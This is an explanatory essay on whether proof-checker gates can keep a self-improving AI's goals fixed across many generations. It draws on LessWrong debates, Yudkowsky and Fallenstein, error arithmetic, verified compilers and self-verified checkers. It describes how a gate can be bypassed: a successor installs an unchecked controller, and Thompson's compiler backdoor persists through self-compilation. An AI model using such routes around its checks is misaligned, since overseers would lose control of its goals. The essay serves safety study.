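# Can a formally verified proof checker keep a self-improving AI's goals fixed across many generations?

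## The claim, where it came from, and the terms it uses

A self-improving AI is a program that can rewrite its own code or write another program to replace it. Each rewrite could change the goal its makers chose, through a bug, an approximation or a misjudgment about what the new code will do. One proposal for preventing this uses a proof checker, a simple program that goes through a formal proof line by line, an approach borrowed from mathematics and chip design. The AI may run a replacement only after the checker has accepted a proof that the replacement still serves the goal. A proved theorem stays true, so the goal should survive any number of replacements. Versions of this argument go back at least to 2006. The shortest one appeared under a 2010 post on LessWrong, an internet forum for discussing AI and rationality.

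### A computer in the Game of Life

The post, *Imagine a world where minds run on physics* by the pseudonymous user cousin_it, is set in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, under a fixed rule. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, every cell is on or off. An "on" cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, an "off" cell turns on if exactly three are, and every other cell is off at the next step. These rules are the entire physics of that world, and they allow patterns of cells that work as computers.

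One such computer could hold in memory a description of its world, including the computer itself. It can describe itself thanks to quining, a programming trick that gives a program access to its own full text. The computer also has actuators, such as a pair of guns that fire gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid). The gliders collide and build things, and what they build depends on the value in one register. The program reasons from axioms about this model to find a value that it can prove will achieve its goal. It then puts that value in the register, which is the only action it ever takes, and halts.

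If the goal is an empty universe, the computer finds an action that wipes out everything, including itself. If the goal is as many copies as possible of some unchanging pattern, it fills the grid with them. A third goal, which surprised cousin_it, is to move an unknown pattern 100 cells to the right and otherwise leave the world alone. The computer has no sensors, so its one action would presumably have to build something that does. The goal doesn't drift in any of these cases, even when the computer takes itself apart for material. This led cousin_it to conclude that stable values may depend more on an accurate model of the world, and of the machine inside it, than on a deep theory of goal systems.

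Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, objected that the goal stays fixed only because the set-up rules out any disturbance to the calculation, and that stability matters more once an AI starts replacing its algorithms. In reply, cousin_it said that the AI's one action may well be to build a second AI with the same utility function (a numerical score for outcomes, which the AI tries to maximise) and a better understanding of its surroundings. Nesov generalised this, saying that any AI can be thought of as a machine that makes a single decision about which program to run next. But then the designers have to know that the first AI is good enough at making that decision. If they don't, it may write a slightly worse successor, which in turn does something a little stupid, and by the trillionth step the world dies.

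The arithmetic supports Nesov's claim. If each replacement preserves the goal with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, the goal survives n replacements with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a trillion, a rate too low for any testing programme to plausibly establish, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving a trillion replacements and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving ten trillion.

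In reply, cousin_it granted the difficulty but claimed that the problem is solved in one case, when physics is known perfectly and the initial AI uses a proof checker, because "math stays true even after a trillion steps". In the formula, the proof is supposed to make ε exactly zero, whereas testing could only make it small. Nesov quoted the claim in slightly different wording, in which the first generation uses a checker to create the second. Neither version includes the argument the claim needs, that the same protection covers the second generation's choice of a third.

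In the next sentence, the author conceded that unknown physics might happen to work in exactly the way that ruins everything. Nobody knows the exact rules of our world, so an AI here cannot be given them as a computer in the Game of Life can. Nesov argued that uncertainty is not an obstacle in itself, since an AI can treat it as part of the problem and make the best decision available. But he thought the AI's starting assumptions matter a great deal, because an AI interprets every observation through its existing theory of its environment. If that theory differs from its makers', the AI will draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and further observations will not correct it. His answer on uncertainty suits an AI that weighs probabilities better than one that relies on proof, because a proof from a false description of the world guarantees nothing about the world. Nesov also objected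 that, even with perfect knowledge of physics, the AI might go on solving problems and never decide anything.

### Yudkowsky's chapter and the example of chips

The participants in this exchange use the term "Friendliness", which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had sketched the argument about proofs several years earlier, while at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006). The chapter appeared in 2008 in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

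He was answering people who say Friendly AI (an AI with motivations that its makers specified) is impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own source code and break any constraint. His first reply is that being able to change its goals doesn't make an AI want to. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. The remaining risk is that an AI trying to keep its goals changes them by mistake when it rewrites itself.

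Nobody can patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it ships, and Intel wrote off $475 million over a division error in its Pentium processor, discovered in 1994. Engineers therefore use machine-verified formal proofs. Yudkowsky writes that a formal proof of ten billion steps is "just as reliable as a proof of ten steps". A human reader would probably miss an error somewhere in the ten billion, but a program applies the same test to every step.

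The theorem-provers of 2006 could not produce such proofs alone, because the number of possibilities they had to search grew exponentially. Human mathematicians avoid that search, but they work informally and sometimes accept a flawed proof. So the engineers had a person choose the next lemma (an intermediate claim), a complex theorem-prover generate the formal steps, and a simple verifier check them. Yudkowsky suggests that a true AI might combine these abilities when it modifies its own code, and that this is one way it could stay "knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of changes.

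Yudkowsky makes the suggestion tentatively, opening with "perhaps". He leaves the details aside and points to related work from 2003 by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The chip example also supports the suggestion less than it might seem to, because chip engineers can write down exactly what a multiplier should compute, but nobody can yet do that for a goal like human welfare. A finished chip also does not design the next one.

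More recent writers have kept the division of labour but given more of the work to machines. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that if a proof of safety is explicit and machine-checkable, people can trust protected machines to design and carry out safe actions. They expect advances in automated theorem proving to make such proofs increasingly routine. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a procedure called "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification of the code, an AI writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and the person runs a small proof checker. In the 2010 claim, by contrast, the AI itself uses the checker on its own replacement.

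### Proofs, theories and checkers

A *theory* is a set of axioms and inference rules in which people or programs write proofs. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA uses S for "the number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of its axioms govern addition:

- (A) x + 0 = x
- (B) x + Sy = S(x + y)

A *formal proof* is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes three lines:

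1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from (B), with S0 for x and 0 for y
2. S0 + 0 = S0, from (A), with S0 for x
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, from lines 1 and 2, replacing equals by equals

A *proof checker* is a program that reads a complete formal proof and accepts it only if every step follows the rules of the theory. To check line 1, it substitutes S0 and 0 into (B) and compares the result with the line symbol by symbol, which requires no understanding of numbers. If someone changes the last line to S0 + S0 = S0, the comparison fails and the checker rejects the proof.

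"Soundness" has two meanings here, and the argument needs both. A *checker* is sound if it accepts only correct proofs in its theory. If a programmer forgets to make the checker compare the right-hand sides of equations, it will accept 1 + 1 = 3 as the last line above, so it is unsound. A *theory* is sound if everything it proves is true. If we add 1 + 1 = 3 to PA as an axiom, the resulting theory is unsound, and even a sound checker will accept its proof that 1 + 1 = 3.

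That enlarged theory is also inconsistent, meaning it proves a contradiction, because PA still proves that 1 + 1 is not 3. But consistency is a weaker property than soundness, and a consistent theory can still prove false things. For example, suppose a program searches through all the proofs of PA for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program runs for ever. Yet by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, adding the axiom "this program eventually stops" to a consistent PA creates no contradiction. The resulting theory is consistent but proves a falsehood about what a program will do. Statements about what programs will do are the kind a self-improving AI would try to prove.

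A *specification* is the formal statement that a proof must establish about a program. For a program that controls a heater, it might be that the output is at most 80 for every temperature reading. A *successor* is the program that an AI writes to replace itself, or the AI after a change to its own code. In the heater example, it could be a faster controller that looks its settings up in a table. A *gate* is the rule that a successor runs only if the checker accepts a proof that it meets the specification. If the table gives 85 for some reading, no correct proof exists in a sound theory, and the old controller keeps running. The old controller also keeps running if the successor meets the specification but no one finds a proof.

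### Why checking is easy and finding is hard

To check a proof, a program compares each line with the axioms and with earlier lines. A longer proof takes longer to check, but the work stays manageable and requires no ingenuity.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. An earlier piece by cousin_it, *AI cooperation in practice*, describes about the simplest method. A program that knows its own source code tries all proofs up to a fixed length, looking for a proof that it returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then for 3, and if all three searches fail it returns 0. (cousin_it argues that it returns 1, using Löb's theorem, a result about what a theory can prove about its own proofs.) Each check is easy, but the number of checks is enormous. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, strings of just 100 symbols. A computer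 that tested a billion billion of them every second would need around 10¹¹² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

Without a limit on proof length, the problem is worse, because no general procedure decides whether a given statement has a proof in PA. A search that has found nothing so far may be about to succeed or may never end. A commenter on *Imagine a world where minds run on physics* pointed out that the imagined computer keeps its values because it never acts without a proven plan, but the post leaves finding the plan and the proof "as an exercise for the computer". A checker can confirm that a design serves the goal, but it doesn't help find such a design.

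Yudkowsky notes that no method can tell, for an arbitrary program, whether it performs multiplication, but engineers still build working multipliers because they choose designs they understand. An AI could likewise consider only successors whose code it writes along with the proof. Because checking a proof is simpler than finding one, the designers would need to trust only the small program that does the checking. The part of the AI that invents successors and proofs can be huge, opaque and full of mistakes, and a sound checker will still reject every incorrect proof.

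### What the guarantee needs

For the goal to survive, the checker must be sound, since one bug may be enough to let a bad successor through. The theory must also be sound. Each generation needs grounds for relying on what the next one proves, and Löb's theorem makes those grounds hard to supply. The specification has to capture the goal. Yudkowsky separates technical failure, where a system does not work as its builders believe, from philosophical failure, where they set out to build the wrong thing, which a checker cannot prevent. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, drawing on experience with provable security in cryptography, feared that people would prove a design safe and then discover an error in the proof or the formalization. The hardware must run the program as the proof models it; Nesov's version of the one-decision AI assumes protected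 hardware. Finally, successors must do something as well as pass the checker. A heater controller that always outputs 0 meets the specification above but never heats the house.

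## How one proof can cover every later generation

When every change to an AI's code carries the same small, independent chance p of damaging its goal, the chance that the goal survives N changes is very nearly e⁻ᴺᵖ. Only the product Np matters, so an AI that makes ten times as many changes needs each of them to be ten times safer. For a billion changes the figures are:

| Chance of damage per change | Chance that the goal survives a billion changes |
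| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% |

In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Fallenstein, a mathematician, why anyone should study self-improving AI with mathematical logic. She answered that if an AI rewrites itself billions of times, the risk of losing its goals must be tiny at each rewrite. A risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough to give it a 99% chance of keeping them.

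Tests cannot show that the failure rate is anywhere near that low. As a rule of thumb, n independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Confirming the rate in the last row of the table would therefore take 300 billion trial changes with no damage. Aviation regulators face a milder version of this problem, since they want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, writes that testers can measure software failure rates down to about one in 10,000, but that a test campaign for the aviation figure could take 114,000 years. The trials would also have to resemble real use. Fallenstein pointed out that an early rewrite has to give the intended results even after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, and nobody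 can simulate that beforehand.

Yudkowsky starts from the same arithmetic in his case for proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post announcing a draft paper on research he had done with Marcello Herreshoff. He wanted to avoid adding a significant "conditionally independent" chance of catastrophe at each change, meaning one that remains even when everything has gone right so far. He said he was not seeking a feeling of absolute safety. He argued that proofs are as strong as their axioms, so if the axioms are true, a longer chain of proofs adds no such chance, whereas statistical testing adds one at each step. He limited the claim to certain kinds of change at some stages of an AI's development, and noted that early changes take place inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

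### The induction

A proof that the next program behaves well does not guarantee that later programs will. Suppose the gate checks only that the heater controller's output never exceeds 80. The old controller writes a successor, proves that it never outputs more than 80, and hands over control. But the successor also contains a routine that installs any newer controller without checking it. That routine installs a third controller that outputs 95, even though the gate checked the second one correctly.

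The remedy is to include the gate in what each successor must satisfy. Let G be the formal statement of the goal, T the theory and K the checker. For any program X, let I(X) be the statement that

1. everything X itself does, apart from starting a successor, meets G; and
2. X starts a successor Y only if K has accepted a proof in T of I(Y).

I appears in its own definition, but this isn't circular, because the second part uses only the text of the statement. A formula can refer to its own text by much the same trick that lets a program read its own source code. Logicians call the general result the diagonal lemma.

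The argument needs four premises:

- (P1) I(X₀) is true, where X₀ is the first program.
- (P2) K is sound, so it accepts only correct proofs in T.
- (P3) T is sound, at least for statements of this form. If T proves I(Y), then I(Y) is true.
- (P4) The machine runs each program as T describes it.

By P1, the first program has the property. Now take any program Xₙ in the chain that has it, and suppose that Xₙ starts a successor, Xₙ₊₁.

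1. K accepted a proof of I(Xₙ₊₁), by the second part of I(Xₙ) together with P4.
2. That proof is correct in T, by P2.
3. I(Xₙ₊₁) is true, by P3.

So each program passes the property on to the next, and by mathematical induction, every program in the chain has it. Computer scientists call a property like this an *invariant*. The argument doesn't depend on the number of generations, so it covers a trillion as well as it covers two. The 2010 claim left out this step, which explains why the second generation's choice of a third is as safe as the first's choice of a second.

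The definition as written keeps the same checker, K, in every generation. A looser definition could let a successor replace K with a faster checker if it also supplied a proof that the new checker accepts nothing K would reject. The induction would need only one extra line.

The makers can argue this way because they reason outside T and are willing to assume that T is sound. A program in the chain that reasons inside T cannot in general do the same, because of Löb's theorem, and this makes it hard for the program to predict what its successor's successors will do.

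### What happens to the error

Any of the premises could be false. Programmers have found bugs in real checkers, and a bug in K might cause it to accept a harmful successor. But every generation uses the same checker, so this risk does not build up as independent risks do.

Let q be the probability that the checker has such a bug, and let r be the chance that a checker with the bug approves a harmful successor at any one change. After N changes, the probability of failure is q × (1 − (1 − r)ᴺ), which rises towards q as N grows but never exceeds it. The next table uses a q of 1% and an r of one in 1,000, and compares the result with independent faults that carry the same one-in-100,000 risk on the first change.

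| Number of changes | Chance of failure, one shared fault | Chance of failure, independent faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1.0% | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1.0% | practically 100% |

Proof replaces a billion small risks with one larger risk, which the builders must reduce before the first change. The risk does not fall to zero, although the 2010 claim seemed to promise that it would. The value of r makes little difference in the long run. Even if an AI tries so many designs on the checker that it hits the bug almost at once, the total risk is still at most q.

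Engineers of safety-critical software use the same reasoning. Software doesn't wear out, Rushby explains, so a fault in it causes a failure every time the circumstances that trigger it come up. For very simple and thoroughly analysed programs, Bev Littlewood suggested that assessors should estimate the probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. By the rule of total probability,

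P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

The first product is zero and the second is at most P(imperfect), so the chance of failure is no greater than the chance that the software is imperfect. Rushby derives this bound for a single use of the software, but it holds for any number of uses, because perfect software never fails. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the method partly to assess the chance that a system never fails in its lifetime.

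Experience can also change the estimate. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues accept that nobody can be certain a program is perfect, and model how the probability of perfection changes as the program runs without failing. A gate that stays the same for a million changes would build up such a record. But the record is only useful if somebody can tell that the successors the gate let through were harmless, and that may take a long time if a successor's goal is subtly damaged.

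Engineers want backups to fail independently, because a shared fault can disable all of them at once. They once hoped that three separately written programs, each failing once in 1,000 uses, could vote on every answer and so fail together only once in a billion uses. Rushby reports that both experiments and theory contradicted this, because failures of the different versions are correlated. A chain of replacements fails if any one of them fails, so a shared fault does less harm there than many separate ones.

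*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies a complicated main system backed by a simple one that may be perfect. It shows that multiplying the chance that the main system fails on a given occasion by the chance that the backup is imperfect gives an upper limit on the chance that both fail on that occasion. If an AI proposes a harmful successor once in 1,000 attempts, and the gate has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the risk on one change is at most one in 100,000. But over a billion changes, the AI will almost certainly propose harmful successors many times, and the limit on the total risk rises to 1%, the chance that the gate is imperfect.

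Some risks do recur at every step. A stray particle can flip a bit in any machine. An AI that learns about its surroundings may also add axioms, each of which could be false. Yudkowsky's condition, that the axioms be true, is easiest to meet if the AI never adds any.

### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates programs from a language that people write into the machine code that processors run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that each version can compile the next. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Adam Chlipala, 2026) proposes such compilers as a test bed for safe self-improvement.

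A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that translation never changes what a program does. Let compile(P) be the machine code the compiler produces from a source program P. The simplest form of the theorem is that, for every P, compile(P) gives the same outputs as P on the same inputs. Let C be the compiler's own source code.

1. C is a source program, so the theorem holds with C in place of P. The machine code compile(C) gives the same outputs as C.
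2. What C does is compute the function "compile", so compile(C) computes that function too.
3. Therefore compile(C) is itself a correct compiler, and whatever it translates keeps its behaviour, including another copy of C.

The same reasoning applies to the third compiler and the fourth. Chlipala points out that, by induction, the final compiler is correct after any number of rounds. The developers prove one theorem, and each round uses a special case of it.

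Few verified compilers can translate themselves. The best known, CompCert, translates the language C but is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, so it cannot translate itself. Chlipala's Fiat Cryptography project includes a compiler for part of Rocq's language, but that part is too limited to write the compiler in.

CakeML, which translates a dialect of the language ML, does compile itself. Its developers defined the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4, another proof assistant, and proved it correct. A tool then turned the function into CakeML source code and proved that the code computes the function. Finally, they evaluated the function on that source code inside HOL4, where every step is a logical inference. This produced the compiler's machine code and a theorem that it correctly translates the source code, so they didn't have to trust an older compiler to do the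 translation.

A compiler of this sort reproduces itself without improving, because when compile(C) translates C, the output is compile(C) again. Chlipala wants each round to yield a compiler that is faster or uses less memory. His challenge is to build a compiler that compiles itself and searches through huge numbers of possible translations, using parallel computing on the scale of deep learning. If that search had a time limit, a faster compiler could try more translations in the next round and find better code. The developers would have to verify more than correct output, since a compiler can translate every program correctly and still leak its users' secrets.

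He chose compilers partly because a definition of correctness already exists and the risk of real-world catastrophe is low. Better compilers are also commercially valuable because they reduce the amount of hardware AI companies need.

Chlipala also recalls an attack Ken Thompson described in 1984. An attacker alters a compiler so that it inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, and inserts both alterations whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker compiles this version, installs it, and restores the original source code. From then on, every new compiler contains both alterations, and nobody can find them by reading the source code. The backdoor is also an invariant, so induction preserves it as reliably as it preserves correctness. P1 must therefore hold for the program that actually runs first, and a clean source file does not establish that.

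Self-compilation supports the induction, but it is an easier task than self-improvement by an AI. The compiler's theorem covers all source programs, so nobody needs a new proof in each round. An AI whose successors follow new designs would need a new proof every time, and its goal would probably be much harder to write down than "keep the program's behaviour".

### Whether self-improvement needs proof at all

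Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that logic was the right tool. In a comment that Muehlhauser read to Fallenstein, he said he would first try a martingale, a random process that models a fair game. He thought it could limit the risk over extremely long periods "even if there is non-trivial stochasticity at every step", that is, even if the outcome of every change is partly random.

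An AI can be given a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means that it has lost its goal for good. If each change may raise or lower the score but on average leaves it at least as high as before, then the average score after N changes is at least the starting score. Because no score is above 1, the average is at most the probability that the score is still above 0. So an AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of keeping its goal, however large N is.

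The mathematics is correct, but somebody has to find such a score and show that changes do not lower it on average. Steinhardt had used a closely related technique in his research on verifying systems with random behaviour. Researchers in that field have a model of the randomness, but nobody has a model of how a rewrite might damage a goal.

Fallenstein answered that martingales allow slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but that most rewrites would still need extremely high confidence. The arithmetic supports her. An AI can lose its goal for the first time only once, so the chances of this happening at each change add up to the total chance of loss. If that total is 1% over a billion changes, the average is one in 100 billion, however the failures are correlated. A few early changes can be much riskier, since chances of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to only about 1.1%, but almost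 all the later changes have to be very safe.

The two argued again in the comments under Muehlhauser's 2013 LessWrong post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Steinhardt said that people predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly reliably without proving anything, and asked why AI should be fundamentally different. Fallenstein replied with a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes, using careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe. She expected that the emulation would either realise how much confidence each change required and stop well short of a billion, or end up with very different values or not working at all. She knew of no way for a human to become confident enough except by using formally verified proofs, but said a convincing case that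 ordinary reasoning could do it would change her mind.

Neither of them had data on how reliable careful reasoning is. Even in mathematics, according to *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, little is known beyond anecdotes about how often published proofs are wrong. But it is hard to believe that human reasoning of any kind has an error rate anywhere near one in 100 billion, so Fallenstein's argument is stronger on this point.

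Steinhardt's second objection, which is harder to answer, was that an AI chooses its own successor's code, so it can choose code that existing verification methods handle well. Fallenstein agreed that this works for the next program. But the millionth AI will use design principles that today's researchers don't understand, so they cannot check its code line by line in advance. They need a general reason to trust it, namely that its predecessor builds only safe successors, as did the predecessor before that. This is the invariant argument again, and it explains why each program must hand on some property to the next, but not why a formal proof has to establish that property.

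Whether testing is enough depends largely on the number of changes. If an AI could reach its final design in 20 large steps, a failure risk of one in 2,000 per step would give it a 99% chance of success, and Rushby considers a risk of that size testable. The tests would still have to reproduce the conditions in which each new version will work, which is probably hardest for large steps. Testing could not provide the same assurance for a billion small rewrites.

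A commenter on Yudkowsky's tiling post asked why a model based on logic should be more relevant to self-improving AI than one based on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its own settings according to which ones win more games. Yudkowsky replied that if someone showed how one economy could build another while keeping a fixed set of basic prices, he would find it an interesting new angle on the problem. He defended the logical model as a way to get started, but conceded that it was very far from how a realistic AI would work.

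Fallenstein expected a realistic AI to reason about most of the world in terms of probabilities rather than prove everything. It might rely on experience alone to judge whether its image-processing code works well, because it could recover from a mistake there. She did not think it could judge the code that checks future rewrites by experience alone.

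## How far the checker itself can be trusted

If every generation uses the same checker, the total risk from the checker is at most q, the chance that it has a dangerous fault. The builders can make q small by keeping the checker short enough for people to read, running several independently written checkers on every proof, or proving the checker correct.

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) lists three conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on a theorem prover. Its logic must be sound (premise P3 in the induction over generations), its source code must be faithful to that logic (P2), and the system that runs the code must execute it correctly (part of P4).

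### A checker short enough to read

Mathematicians and engineers write formal proofs with proof assistants, large programs that search for proof steps, simplify formulas and fill in routine details. Nobody could be sure that all of that code is correct, so many proof assistants keep the rules of the logic in a small kernel, and only the kernel can create objects of the type "theorem". A bug elsewhere can make a proof attempt fail, but it shouldn't turn a false statement into a theorem. In another design, the proof assistant writes out the whole proof and a separate, simple program checks it.

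HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, in which one can make general statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects. Its kernel has ten basic rules of inference and about 400 lines of code. Even code this short can be wrong. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison recalls errors in both the logic and the program of earlier versions of HOL. At least once, someone announced that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, but the supposed solution turned out to be the result of a bug in the prover.

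Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems involved renaming variables. For example, for every number x there is a number y different from x. One rule of logic allows a user to replace x with any other expression for a number. If the user chooses y, and the program only swaps the letters, the result is "there is a number y different from y", which is false. A correct kernel avoids this clash by renaming the original y first. The rule takes one line in a textbook, but the code that handles such clashes is among the most intricate in HOL Light's kernel.

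A 400-line kernel also depends on much longer programs to run it, so someone who reads the whole kernel has read only a very small part of the software involved. Davis and Myreen say that typical systems for running OCaml or Common Lisp, two languages used to write proof assistants, have 15 to 50 megabytes of source code.

### Several checkers for the same proof

If a proof assistant can export its proofs, other people can write programs to recheck them. In *Self-Checking Prover Study Final Report*, Gordon, Herbert and colleagues describe an early example, a version of HOL that records its proofs and a companion program that checks them. HOL Light can also export proofs to Isabelle, which has a similar logic but a very different internal design. Harrison thinks the two are unlikely to contain the same bug.

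Lean, the proof assistant that AI companies have mostly adopted, has an official kernel and several external checkers. Chris Bailey wrote one of them, nanoda, from scratch in another programming language. Another, lean4lean, adds less protection because Mario Carneiro derived it directly from the official kernel. According to its description in Lean's Kernel Arena, a public set of tests for these programs, lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares some of the kernel's bugs.

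If two checkers each have a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, and those chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are faulty. The real figure is probably higher, because separately written programs tend to fail in the same places. Requiring every checker to accept a proof also means that more valid proofs are rejected. In the arena's tests, lean4lean accepted none of the invalid proofs but rejected seven of the 150 valid ones.

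### What a proof about a checker can establish

A verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. Suppose K checks proofs in a theory T. The correctness proof might show that K accepts only correct proofs in T. This is a statement about strings of symbols, and T may be able to prove it. A more ambitious proof would show that every statement whose proof K accepts is true. If T could prove that, it could also prove that K never accepts a proof of 0 = 1, and therefore that T is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. To prove that the statements are true, the developers must work in a stronger theory or leave an assumption unproved.

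Harrison ran into this limit when he used HOL Light to verify HOL Light. He proved two results that come close to what Gödel's theorem forbids:

- HOL with one additional axiom proves that ordinary HOL is consistent.
- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Harrison showed that a logic is consistent by giving a model of it, which assigns a set to every type of object in the logic. HOL's axiom of infinity requires one type with infinitely many members, and the set of whole numbers can represent that type. HOL also has a type for the sets of those objects, another for sets of such sets, and so on. Each requires a larger infinite set than the last, and HOL cannot prove that any single set is large enough to contain them all. Harrison's extra axiom is that such a set exists, which he considers harmless because standard set theory proves it. Without the axiom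 of infinity, every type can be finite, and they all fit inside an infinite set that HOL already has.

The second theorem leaves out the axiom of infinity, so it covers a weaker logic than the one people use. It is still useful, because the renaming bugs would have produced a contradiction with or without that axiom, and a proof about the weaker logic would have exposed them. A bug in HOL Light could in principle have made it accept a false proof of its own correctness, but Isabelle could check that proof too.

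Harrison proved his theorems about a detailed model of the kernel, not the program itself. The model left out some of the code's memory-saving shortcuts and the rules for defining new constants and types. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions. They also produced a kernel in the language of CakeML, the compiler that compiles itself, and proved that this kernel follows the rules of the logic.

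Candle, a runnable version of HOL Light, grew out of that work. Its developers used CakeML's verified compiler to extend the result to machine code. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem the running program produces is true under the standard meaning of higher-order logic. Because HOL4 has essentially the same logic as Candle, they had to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists. The main proof is complete, and Ramana Kumar, one of the developers, now has a company that uses Candle.

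Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) needed a similar assumption for a more direct form of self-trust, in which HOL concludes that a statement is true whenever a copy of HOL, described inside HOL, proves it. They assumed roughly that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that standard set theory cannot prove it exists.

Other projects make different compromises:

- **MetaCoq**, now called MetaRocq, is a checker for the core language of Rocq, and its developers verified it in Rocq. To compare two expressions, the checker simplifies both, so the developers need to know that simplification always comes to an end. This property implies that Rocq is consistent, so they take it as an axiom. Their main theorem is about a program written in Rocq's own language, not about machine code, and it leaves out some features of the full system. Ordinary Rocq users still depend on the original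 kernel, which has no such proof.
- **Metamath Zero**, by Carneiro, aims at a small checker whose machine code accepts a theorem only if the theorem has a proof. The claim is about the existence of proofs and not about their truth, so Peano arithmetic should be strong enough to prove it. The proof must still assume that a formal description of the processor is accurate. When Carneiro published the design in 2020, he had not yet finished the proof.
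- **Lean4lean** is also an attempt to verify a checker for Lean, using Lean. That work is unfinished. It does not yet cover nested inductive types, a way of defining data structures that contain other data structures, such as a tree whose branches form a list. The known argument that Lean is consistent assumes infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.

Relying on a strong theory does not make these results suspect in practice, because most mathematicians would accept Harrison's additional axiom without hesitation. The unverified parts of the programs are more likely to cause trouble.

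### Milawa: replacing a checker with a better one

A self-improving AI may benefit from improving its checker too. Formal proofs are extremely long when every step has to be elementary, and a faster checker would let the AI consider more ambitious designs. Jared Davis showed in his 2009 dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, how a system can improve its checker without requiring its users to trust anything new. His theorem prover, Milawa, starts with a simple checker called Level 1 and replaces it ten times, ending with Level 11.

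Level 1 accepts only the most basic steps, and Davis made it simple enough for people to inspect. To get from "A or B" to "B or A", a Level 1 proof needs the line "not A or A", followed by an application of a rule called Cut. The Level 2 checker accepts this as one step. It also has a rule for regrouping "or" statements, which would take eight steps at Level 1. Level 2 has 26 of these new rules, and a long proof may use each of them many times.

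Before Milawa will switch to a new checker, someone must prove what Davis calls its *fidelity claim*. For a new checker K′, the claim is:

> For every statement φ, if K′ accepts a proof of φ, then there is a proof of φ that Level 1 accepts.

The replacement process goes as follows:

1. The user writes a proof of the fidelity claim for Level 2, using only Level 1 steps.
2. Level 1 checks the proof. If the theory is sound, the claim is true, and Milawa can safely switch to Level 2.
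3. The user proves that everything Level 3 accepts also has a Level 1 proof. This time, Level 2 checks the argument.
4. Level 2 accepts it, so a Level 1 proof of the same claim must exist, even if nobody ever writes it out. The claim about Level 3 is therefore true as well.

The same reasoning justifies trusting the checkers up to Level 11. Each new checker replaces the one before it but must always meet the Level 1 standard, so small errors cannot build up from one level to the next.

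Davis used Level 11 itself to help find the proofs, before anyone had reason to trust it. He then translated the proof about each level into steps that the level below could check. Yudkowsky proposed the same division of labour for AI.

The first replacement was the hardest. The proof about Level 2 contained 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes. For the complete series, the figures were 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes. Davis and Myreen compared the levels by having Milawa construct one moderately difficult proof at each of them. At Level 1, the attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Some of the other results were:

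| Level | What it adds | Proof size (millions of memory cells) | Time to check (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Basic logical rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules for equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later methods | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Records of assumptions used in rewriting | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | Simple rewriting | 129 | 440 |
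| 10 | Conditional rewriting | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

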